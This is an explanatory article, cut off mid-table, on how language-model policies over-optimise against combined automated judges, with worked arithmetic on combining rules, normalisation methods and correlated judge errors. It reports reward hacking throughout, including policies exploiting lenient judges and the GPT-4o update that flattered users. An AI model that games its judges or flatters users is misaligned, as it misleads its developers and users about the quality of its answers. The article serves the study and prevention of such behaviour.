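# Over-optimisation of language models against combined automated judges

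## What are combined automated judges, and what is over-optimisation?

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further by having a grader score their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a script can often do the grading by comparing an answer with the known solution or running a program against its tests. No such script exists for medical advice or essays, and paying people to grade every answer in a training run would cost too much, so developers use other models as graders.

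The model under training is the *policy*. A *judge* is any automated grader of its answers, and an *ensemble* is a set of judges whose scores are combined into one number by a formula. The scores stand in for *target quality*, which is what the developers want from the answers, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. *Over-optimisation* is continued optimisation that raises the judges' score while target quality stalls or falls. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the policy still improves at something in such a run, but what improves is its score, which no longer matches what users want. When the gain in score comes from a judge's mistakes, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

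### Three kinds of judge

Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a blood thinner. The policy answers that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, that paracetamol is usually the better choice, and that a pharmacist should confirm. Three kinds of judge could score this answer. The scores below are invented.

A *reward model* is a language model with a new output layer that gives a single number, the score. It is trained on pairs of answers, each marked with the one people preferred, to score the preferred answer higher. In the usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, only the difference between two scores has meaning. The probability that a person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−difference), where the difference is the first score minus the second. If the warfarin answer scores 1.7 and a vaguer one scores 0.4, the reward model predicts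 a 79 per cent chance that a person picks the warfarin answer.

A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade answers, for example from 1 to 10. It might give the warfarin answer an 8. It needs no preference data, but it has its own biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) documented a bias towards whichever answer comes first in a comparison, and another towards long answers even when they are less clear or accurate.

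A *rubric checker* is also a prompted language model, but it answers a list of yes-or-no questions written for the particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls that the answer should avoid 0.9. The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. For the warfarin answer the rubric might ask:

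| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises bleeding risk | 1.0 | yes |
| Offers a safer painkiller | 0.7 | yes |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | 0.3 | no |
| Avoids advising a change in warfarin dose | 0.9 | yes |

That makes 2.6 out of 2.9, or 0.90. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which did somewhat better than the weighted sum. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, this method beat a plain 1-to-10 judge by up to 31 per cent in relative terms.

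A rubric narrows the question a judge has to answer, but the judge is still a fallible model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate checkers with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and common choice, agreed with the majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. Most of its errors were too generous, which is the kind of error a policy can exploit.

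### From scores to a changed model

The simplest way to use a judge is *best-of-n*, which draws n answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but a larger n optimises more strongly for the judge's score.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. A common recent method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues) and compares each answer's score with the rest of the group. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four answers that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.65 and advantages of about +1.5, +0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. The update makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely, then the process repeats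 with new samples.

A judge's errors do harm only when they differ between the answers in a group. If the judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, the excess disappears when the mean is subtracted. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences. If three answers score 0.90 and the fourth scores 0.91 because of some quirk in the judge, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.7, more than the clearly best answer got in the example above. Once a policy is good enough that its answers to a prompt are nearly equal in quality, it may be learning mostly from the judge's quirks.

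### How far the policy has moved

Researchers usually measure how far optimisation has moved a policy by its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the starting model. Each answer the new policy produces has one probability under the new policy and another under the starting model. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the new policy's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every answer the new policy produces is exactly twice as likely as it was under the starting model, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

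A *KL penalty* uses the same quantity to lower scores during training, subtracting a coefficient β times each answer's log-ratio from its score. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.3 points, so the judge's score for it has to be at least that much higher to justify the change.

For best-of-n, the standard formula gives the divergence directly:

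KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, went up to n = 12,500. The logarithm of 12,500 is 9.43, and subtracting the fraction (n − 1)/n, which is almost exactly 1, leaves about 8.4 nats. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts already took roughly 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

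*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However many samples one draws, selection can at most pick the good output every time, which is a move of 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 8.4 at n = 12,500. The formula is close to the true value when every individual answer is very improbable, so it should be a fair guide for long free-form text.

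### The gold-judge design

Over-optimisation was a known problem before anyone had measured it well. Plotting target quality throughout a training run takes a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" judge to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score during training.

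The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, then flattened, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score's gain over the starting policy with two formulas:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α governs the early gain and β governs how quickly over-optimisation reduces it (this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient). The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so a search that reaches four times the KL divergence of the peak does no better than no search. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

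Larger proxies had a smaller β, which means a later and higher peak. More preference data also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence (Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes). The KL penalty did not improve the gold score reachable at a given divergence and worked much like stopping early, though they thought this might depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL figures from the two methods are hardly comparable.

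How far can one safely push a proxy trained on a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took this up with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In their simplified model, where gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain over the starting policy can be at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

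K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. A developer should therefore let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the data, which is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40 per cent. The best gold scores in the experiments followed the predicted curve closely, although for the smallest proxy the data were not enough to distinguish √log M from log M. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

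The same design is now used for rubric checkers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on GPT-4o-mini's rubric scores and had three frontier models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, grade the same answers on the same rubrics. These three were *held-out judges*, meaning that their scores were never used as rewards in training. The training score rose sharply while the held-out score levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the training judge newly credited, the share that all three held-out judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent over the run. On HealthBench, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close together and the rejected share ranged from 15 to 21 per cent.

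The problem occurs with more than one training method. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it in reinforcement learning, in methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and in selection among finished answers.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged a large limitation of a gold judge, which is that it is also a model. If people's labels fail to reflect what people want, an experiment that replaces people with a model cannot show this. Gao and colleagues also warned that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, in which case a gold judge would miss mistakes it shares with its proxies.

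### Why developers combine judges, and how the combination fails

One reason to combine reward models is that their training labels are noisy. Human annotators agree with one another only about 60 to 75 per cent of the time, according to figures that Coste and colleagues collected, so every reward model learns partly from random errors in its labels. Several reward models will not all learn the same errors, so averaging their scores cancels some of them.

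Another reason to combine judges is that opposite biases should partly offset each other. The preference for long answers, for example, varies between model families. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of how to correct such biases, tested judges on pairs of answers, one an expanded version of the other. A Llama judge and two others tended to favour the longer version, a Claude judge slightly favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

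The choice of judge also affects the trained policy. In an unrelated paper with the same short title, *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model against each of five judges in turn, using the same rubrics. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, and no judge produced the best policy on every medical theme. After training against GPT-OSS-120B, 97 per cent of the model's answers ran into a 4,000-character limit, up from about 4 per cent. A developer who cannot predict which judge will cause this kind of problem has some reason to combine judges, although a plain average of two judges did not beat the better of the two.

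Sometimes the judges measure different things. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that combines a rubric score, an overall score and code checks for constraints that a program can verify. On a test of instruction-following, training with the full combination worked better than training with any part tried alone.

Combining judges works best if they fail in different cases. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), an early study of reward-model ensembles, identifies this assumption as the basis of the method. The combination can fail in two ways.

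An ensemble can fail through one *exploitable judge*, whose score rises with some feature that the policy can produce but that adds no quality. Coste and colleagues note that averaging does not prevent this, because if one judge overrates an answer and the others score it correctly, the average is still too high, and the policy can keep raising it. The ensemble's vulnerability depends on the formula that combines the scores.

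A combined judge can also fail through a *shared error*, which all the judges make on the same answer. If every judge mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, a confident wrong answer scores well with all of them, and their agreement makes the score look more trustworthy than it is. How often this happens depends on how correlated the judges' errors are.

In an experiment from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average log-probability that four language models, including the policy itself, assigned to the word "Yes" when evaluating a solution to a school mathematics problem. Accuracy improved for a while, then fell as the combined reward kept rising. The average cannot show whether one of the four models or all of them had begun to score solutions too highly.

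## How does the rule for combining scores decide which judge can be exploited?

Fooling a judge helps a policy only if it raises the combined score. This depends on the *combining rule*, the formula that turns several judges' scores into one. Under some rules, misleading one judge is enough, while under others the policy needs an answer that misleads several judges or all of them.

Write R₁, R₂, … Rₖ for the scores that k judges give to the same answer. These are the usual rules:

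| Rule | Combined result | How an answer can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k | Raise any judge's score |
| Weighted sum | w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ | Raise any judge's score, above all one with a large weight |
| Median | the middle score | Raise the scores of more than half the judges |
| Minimum | the lowest score | Raise whichever score is lowest |
| Variance penalty | mean − λ × variance | Raise the scores together |
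| Any judge passes | pass if at least one judge passes it | Convince one judge |
| Majority | pass if more than half the judges pass it | Convince more than half |
| Unanimity | pass if every judge passes it | Convince all of them |

The mean is the easiest rule to exploit. With three judges, inflating one judge's score by 3 points adds 1 point to the mean, whatever scores the other two give. A prompted judge on a 1-to-10 scale can add at most 3 points this way, because its score can rise by at most 9. A reward model has no top score, so the gain has no fixed limit. In a weighted sum, a trick's gain from each judge is the judge's weight times the rise in its score. If padding an answer raises judge 1's score by 0.2 and judge 2's by 2, judge 2 is the better target even with a quarter of judge 1's weight.

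When the combined score is the median of three judges' scores, exploiting one judge can raise it only to the higher of the other two scores. To raise it further, the policy has to exploit a second judge.

The minimum, or *worst-case objective*, depends only on the lowest score. Once the policy has raised that score above the second lowest, the judge that gave the second lowest becomes the target, so the policy can keep gaining only by raising all the scores.

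The *variance-penalised objective* subtracts a penalty for disagreement. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Coste and colleagues got their best results with λ at 0.5. A small rise in judge i's score changes the objective by that rise times

(1/k) × [1 − 2λ(Rᵢ − mean)]

With λ at 0.5, the bracket reaches zero when judge i's score is one point above the mean. Suppose two judges give an answer a 6. Raising the third judge's score from 6 to 7.5 increases the objective by 0.25 points, which is the most the policy can gain by exploiting that judge alone. Above 7.5 the objective falls, and at 9 it is back to its starting value.

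As a side effect, the penalty can reward the policy for slightly lowering an answer's scores from the two judges that rate it highly. Scores of 9, 9 and 5 combine to 5.89, whereas 8, 8 and 5 combine to 6.00.

*Helping or Herding?* subtracts the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. If every score doubles, the mean and the standard deviation also double, but the variance quadruples, so a developer who penalises variance has to halve λ to keep the same rankings.

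### Four answers and three judges

The following scores are invented, as are the figures for true quality, which in practice nobody would have. λ is 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Judges' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 7.00 | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |
| B: exploits judge 3 | 6 | 6, 6, 10 | 7.33 | 6 | 6 | 5.56 |
| C: bad, but fools all three | 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 9.00 | 9 | 9 | 9.00 |
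| D: the best, but disputed | 9 | 9, 9, 5 | 7.67 | 9 | 5 | 5.89 |

The mean ranks B above A, so a policy that can produce either learns to exploit judge 3. The other three rules rank B below A. But the minimum and the variance penalty also rank D, the best answer, below A because one judge underrates it.

The median looks like the best of the four rules here because it puts B last and D level with C at the top. This works because most of the judges happen to be right about both B and D. If judge 3 had given D a 5 because it alone detected an invented citation, D would be a bad answer with the same scores, and no rule that uses only the scores could distinguish the two cases.

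C comes first under every rule except the median, where it ties for first. The judges agree perfectly on C, so a penalty for disagreement subtracts nothing from its score.

GRPO, the group-based training method from the previous section, trains on each answer's advantage over the rest of its group. If the four answers form a group and the reward is the mean, A gets an advantage of −0.99, B −0.55, C +1.65 and D −0.11. With the minimum, A gets +0.17, B −0.51, C +1.52 and D −1.18. Training on the minimum therefore pushes the policy away from D, its best answer, more than twice as hard as from B, the answer that exploits judge 3.

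Coste and colleagues favour the minimum, arguing that it prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one judge does not overestimate the answer. Under that condition, the combined score never exceeds the answer's true quality, but a higher score can still go to a worse answer. Moving from D to A raises the minimum from 5 to 7 while true quality falls from 9 to 7, even though no judge has overrated either answer. The experiments on conservative objectives are relevant to how often this happens.

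### Votes

Many judges return a verdict of pass or fail. If every judge passes answers whose scores reach the same threshold, each voting rule corresponds to a rule for combining scores. An answer passes unanimously if its lowest score reaches the threshold, by majority vote if its median score does, and under "any judge passes" if its highest score does.

Suppose judge 1 passes 30 per cent of bad answers, and judges 2 and 3 pass 5 per cent each. If their errors are independent, at least one judge passes a bad answer with probability 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 37 per cent. All three pass it with probability 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.075 per cent. A majority passes it about 3 per cent of the time, nearly always because judge 1 and one other judge both err.

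There could also be a 2 per cent chance that the answer contains something that fools all three judges at once, such as a confident tone. Alternatively, the policy could have learned to fool judge 1 every time.

| Rule | Independent errors | With a 2% shared error | With judge 1 always fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge passes | 37% | 38% | 100% |
| Majority | 3.1% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| Unanimity | 0.075% | 2.1% | 0.25% |

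If the policy can always fool judge 1, the decision depends only on judges 2 and 3. A unanimity rule still requires both of them to pass the output, which is a strict test, but a majority rule requires only one, because judge 1 already supplies one of the two votes needed. One exploited judge therefore weakens the majority rule much more than you would expect from its low starting figure.

The shared error matters far more under the unanimity rule, where it accounts for nearly all of the 2.1 per cent. Adding more judges with the same weakness would not bring the figure below 2 per cent.

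The chance of a false pass grows quickly as the policy searches over more answers. If it draws 100 bad answers, the chance that at least one passes every judge is about 7 per cent with independent errors and about 88 per cent with the shared error. This calculation assumes that the 100 answers are independent. Real answers to one prompt resemble each other, so some prompts would yield many false passes and others none. Training makes the problem worse than search alone does, because rewarding a false pass makes similar answers more likely in the next round.

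Strict voting also rejects good answers. If each of three judges independently fails 10 per cent of good answers, a majority vote passes 97 per cent of them and a unanimous vote passes only 73 per cent.

### Lenient judges and arbitrary offsets

A judge can be lenient without being exploitable. If judge 3 adds 2 points to every answer, good or bad, the mean of three judges rises by two-thirds of a point for every answer. This changes neither the ranking of the answers nor their advantages in GRPO.

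Under the minimum, the same judge does no direct harm but adds little protection. Its score is rarely the lowest, and it can lower an answer's combined score only if it would otherwise have scored that answer more than 2 points below both of the others. The developer therefore runs three judges but effectively has the protection of two. If a judge is instead 2 points too strict, its score is nearly always the lowest and so becomes the combined score, and the policy can gain by exploiting that judge alone.

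Constant leniency also distorts the remaining rules. A very lenient judge always gives the highest score, so the median of three becomes the higher of the other two scores, and fooling either of those judges is enough. Under the variance penalty, the lenient judge loses influence. If λ is 0.5 and the other two judges agree, a small change in the lenient judge's score has almost no effect on the combined result when that judge is 1.5 points more generous than the others. If it is more generous than that, raising its score lowers the combined result.

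A judge is exploitable when its score varies with something the policy controls. Suppose judge 3 adds its 2 points only when an answer ends by recommending a doctor. It is now less lenient on average than before, but the mean gives such an answer two-thirds of a point more than the same answer without the recommendation. Every group that contains both versions pushes the policy towards recommending doctors. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, observed that a policy trained on a reward model for harmlessness often told users to consult a doctor, psychologist or lawyer, while one trained on a helpfulness model drifted towards writing lists. The judge's average score would not reveal such a weakness, so a developer would have to change one feature of an answer while holding quality fixed and see whether the score changes.

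For reward models, even the offset can change from prompt to prompt. Only score differences matter in the Bradley–Terry model, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the training loss. Two reward models could agree on every comparison, yet one might score 5 points higher than the other on a question about warfarin and 5 points lower on a question about tax. The minimum would then be the second model's score on the warfarin question and the first model's score on the tax question, only because of the offsets.

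*Helping or Herding?* calls the median and the minimum "meaningless" in this situation and corrects it during training. The correction adds a term to the loss:

η × (score of preferred answer + score of rejected answer)²

η is a small positive number. The term pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero, which gives all the models roughly the same midpoint. A model that learns from labels on single answers, such as whether a summary is consistent with its source, does not need the correction. The plain mean does not need it either, because a constant that applies to every answer to a prompt cannot change their order.

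Aligning the midpoints of the judges' scores does not equalise their spread. If one judge's scores run from −4 to +4 and another's from −1 to +1, and the two broadly agree, the minimum will mostly be the first judge's score on poor answers and the second's on good ones.

### The judge with the widest spread

Spread matters just as much in a sum. Suppose that a correctness judge and a style judge score a group of four answers, and the reward is the sum of the two scores (again invented):

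| Answer | Correctness | Style | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 | −1.07 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 | +1.60 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 12 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 0.00 | −0.97 |

The two judges have equal weight, but the style scores have a standard deviation of 2.24 and the correctness scores only 0.71. The sum therefore ranks the answers exactly as the style judge does and puts the most correct answer last. In general, a judge's influence within a group is its weight times the standard deviation of its scores in that group. When the weights are equal, a policy gains most by raising the score with the widest spread, even if the developer meant the judges to count equally.

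*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on a model that turns symbolic music into programs, warns that high-variance parts of a summed reward can dominate the advantage even when the other parts have substantial weights. *MO-GRPO* (2025) treats this as a form of reward hacking, in which GRPO optimises one objective at the expense of the rest. Its method reweights each reward according to its variance so that all of them contribute evenly, and learned more stably than GRPO in experiments on machine translation and instruction-following.

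GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, with optional weights. It then normalises the totals across the whole training batch so that updates do not grow with the number of rewards. The final column of the table shows the advantages before this last step. Answer 1 has moved from last place to second, and answer 4, the least correct, has dropped to last.

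Liu and colleagues had a further reason for normalising each check's scores separately, as GDPO does. Suppose two checks each give 0 or 1, and the policy samples two answers. If one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). If the better answer passes both checks, GRPO gives the same advantages, although the difference in quality is larger, while GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41. Another of their illustrations does not work. In it, one check passes only the first two of three answers and the other passes only the third. The two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and separate normalisation cannot resolve the disagreement, although Liu and colleagues describe GDPO's advantages as non-zero.

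GDPO's measured gains over GRPO were moderate in a tool-calling task where the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, against 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and produced the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time, against 76.3 per cent. The rewards came from program checks and known answers, so the experiment tests how rewards are combined but not whether the method resists exploitation of fallible judges.

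A judge that gives every answer in a group the same score contributes nothing under either method, because every score equals the group's mean. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *JudgePanel* while training a language model to act as a judge. Their format reward stopped improving after about 50 steps because nearly every sample satisfied it, while the reward for a correct verdict was still informative. They raised the weight of any reward below a target level and lowered the weight of any reward above it, which worked better than fixed weights.

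Separate normalisation can magnify trivial differences when a judge's scores are almost, but not exactly, the same. In a sum, a tiny quirk in one judge's scores is negligible beside differences of several points from the others, but GDPO can give it as much weight as a real difference in quality. GDPO also amplifies rare passes. If a strict judge passes one answer in a group of 16, that answer gets an advantage of +3.9 from the judge, compared with +1 when half the group passes, so the first answer that fools a strict judge is reinforced unusually strongly. GDPO makes a judge's influence independent of its scale but does not correct its errors, and it can increase the influence of an exploitable judge whose scores would have too little spread to matter in a sum.

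### When weights fail

Even with normalisation, changing a reward's weight does not reliably change how much the policy prioritises it. In an experiment on competition mathematics, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The length reward was much easier to earn. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy earned it almost fully within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

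Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent, but it had been 85.6 per cent before training. A developer could apply the same condition to judges, for example by counting a style score only if a correctness judge passes the answer. A model would then gain nothing by exploiting the style judge alone. But fooling the correctness judge would make both rewards available, so the condition makes sense only if that judge is the harder one to fool.

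OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

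The company called this an early assessment. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and thought each change may have played a part. It published neither the weights nor the formula, so outsiders cannot check how much the new signal contributed. In its first statement on the episode, the company gave the simpler explanation that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

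The account fits the arithmetic of a weighted sum. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer, and two separate changes each add 0.2 points. With either change alone, the answer still loses 0.1 points overall, so testing that change reveals no problem. With both, it gains 0.1 points, and training starts to favour flattery. This would explain how changes that each looked beneficial could cause trouble together, as OpenAI reported.

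Before release, offline evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same sort of data that the new reward used, so they were likely to have the same bias towards agreeable answers. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

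### Making a sum require every property

A plain sum lets a very high score from one judge make up for a low score from another. Wang and colleagues wanted a sum that rewards an answer for being good in every respect, and they derived one from the Bradley–Terry model. They choose a reference answer for each prompt and replace the raw score r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the reference answer's score and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. So u is the logarithm of the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. Adding these logarithms corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so if judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the prompt and the answer, the sum of the two transformed scores is the log-probability that the answer beats its reference on both.

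Their example compares two answers judged on two properties. The first has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on each property. The second has a 45 per cent chance on one and a 99 per cent chance on the other. The raw Bradley–Terry scores for each answer sum to about 4.39, so training on the sum favours neither. After the transformation, the answers are compared by the products of their probabilities, which are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for the second. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training then raises the first answer's probability relative to the second's by a factor of about 1.8.

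The transformation also limits how much a model can gain by exploiting one judge. The transformed score rises almost linearly with the raw score well below the reference, flattens out above it, and can never exceed zero. An answer that already matches the reference can therefore gain at most 0.69 from that judge, however high its raw score. Under raw scores, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies its relative probability by about 10, even though the reward model probably cannot measure that difference. Under transformed scores, the same change multiplies it by 1.01.

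If we treat the points in the earlier table as reward-model scores and set every reference at 7, the four answers total −0.38 for C, −2.08 for A, −2.38 for D and −2.68 for B, the same order as under the variance penalty. The exploited judge no longer raises B's rank, but D still ranks below A, and C still comes first. The independence assumption also does not suit an ensemble whose judges all measure the same thing. If three identical judges each give an answer a 90 per cent chance, the combined figure is 73 per cent, because the formula counts one opinion three times.

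Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with two 220-million-parameter reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the median of the starting policy's answers on both properties. The transformed sum won more often in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. It had an advantage even close to the starting policy, where they expected little reward hacking, so they attributed that advantage to the better way of combining scores. Further from the starting policy, the raw sum's results worsened and the gap widened. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the small ones, so it may have shared some of their errors and failed to detect them.

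The subtraction and the log-sigmoid both matter. In a test with the helpfulness model alone, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing. Applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores gave worse results than no transformation, because a raw score of zero means something different on each prompt. The reference also serves in place of a weight. Lowering it for one judge makes that judge's score flatten out sooner, so training then concentrates on the others. The team set the reference from samples, for example at the 75th percentile of the starting policy's helpfulness scores, and said these choices were probably not optimal.

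### Capping each judge

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) limited the gain from each judge more directly. They assumed that each component of a reward is a useful guide up to some level, called its *proxy point*, and misleading above it. Training should bring each component to its proxy point but not beyond it.

They tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to write the next line of everyday conversations. One component of the reward measured how much a reply's wording overlapped with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking or informing. As a stand-in for target quality, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity. When they trained on either component alone, quality rose and then fell, and the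 component's score at the peak was its proxy point. The best pair of scores differed from the two points found separately, because the components were correlated and training on one also changed the other's score. Using the pair gave better results than using the separate points.

During training, this method raises a component's weight while its average score is below its target and lowers the weight once the average is above it. The most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to its starting point while holding each component at its target. In that version, a weight could become negative and push an excessive score back down. A version that only required each component to reach its target did slightly worse, perhaps because the intent score drifted past its proxy point. The simplest version, which maximised the weighted sum with a ceiling on each component, did worse than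 both, which the team attributed to unstable training. Setting the targets 10 per cent too high or too low also reduced quality.

If each judge's score in the four-answer example is capped at 7, A and C tie for first with 21, and B and D both total 19. Training then no longer favours C over A, but it also no longer rewards answers better than A. Moskovitz and colleagues instead apply their targets to the policy's average score, so some answers can exceed a target as long as others fall short.

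The method needs to know where the proxy points lie, which cannot be determined from the judges' scores. Moskovitz and colleagues first found them by repeatedly measuring target quality over several training runs. A later variant searched for the targets within a single run but still had to measure target quality. They tested only two components, and they call for experiments with more components and a wider range of workable targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a baseline with one learned reward model, and set the target by plotting the policy's scores against a gold model's.

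## What does optimisation pressure do to the judges' errors?

When answers from a policy are selected by score, an overrated answer is more likely to win than an underrated one. The winner's score therefore tends to be too high, even if scoring errors average zero, and the excess grows as the search widens. Without selection, such errors would do little harm, because underrated answers would balance overrated ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how much of this excess can remain when the score is the mean of several judges with correlated errors.

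### The parts of a score

Once the judges' scores are on a common scale, each score is a sum of four parts:

score = quality + prompt offset + shared error + judge-specific error

Suppose three judges score an answer whose true quality is 6 (the figures are invented):

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Prompt offset | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Shared error | +1 | +1 | +1 |
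| Judge-specific error | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Score | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The prompt offset is a judge's constant leniency or strictness on this prompt, so it does not change how the mean score ranks the answers. Shared and judge-specific errors vary from answer to answer, so they can change the ranking. Both average zero over the answers the policy might give, because the offset includes any constant part. In this example, the offsets and the judge-specific errors cancel in the mean. The mean is 7, which is one point too high because of the shared error.

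### How many judges is an ensemble worth?

Suppose there are J judges. Each judge's total error, shared and specific together, has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here that means J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². The mean is the sum divided by J, which divides the variance by J²:

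variance of the mean error = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

With independent judges, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/J. The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance as the actual ensemble:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for samples in which respondents resemble one another.

| Correlation | 2 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
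|---|---|---|---|---|---|
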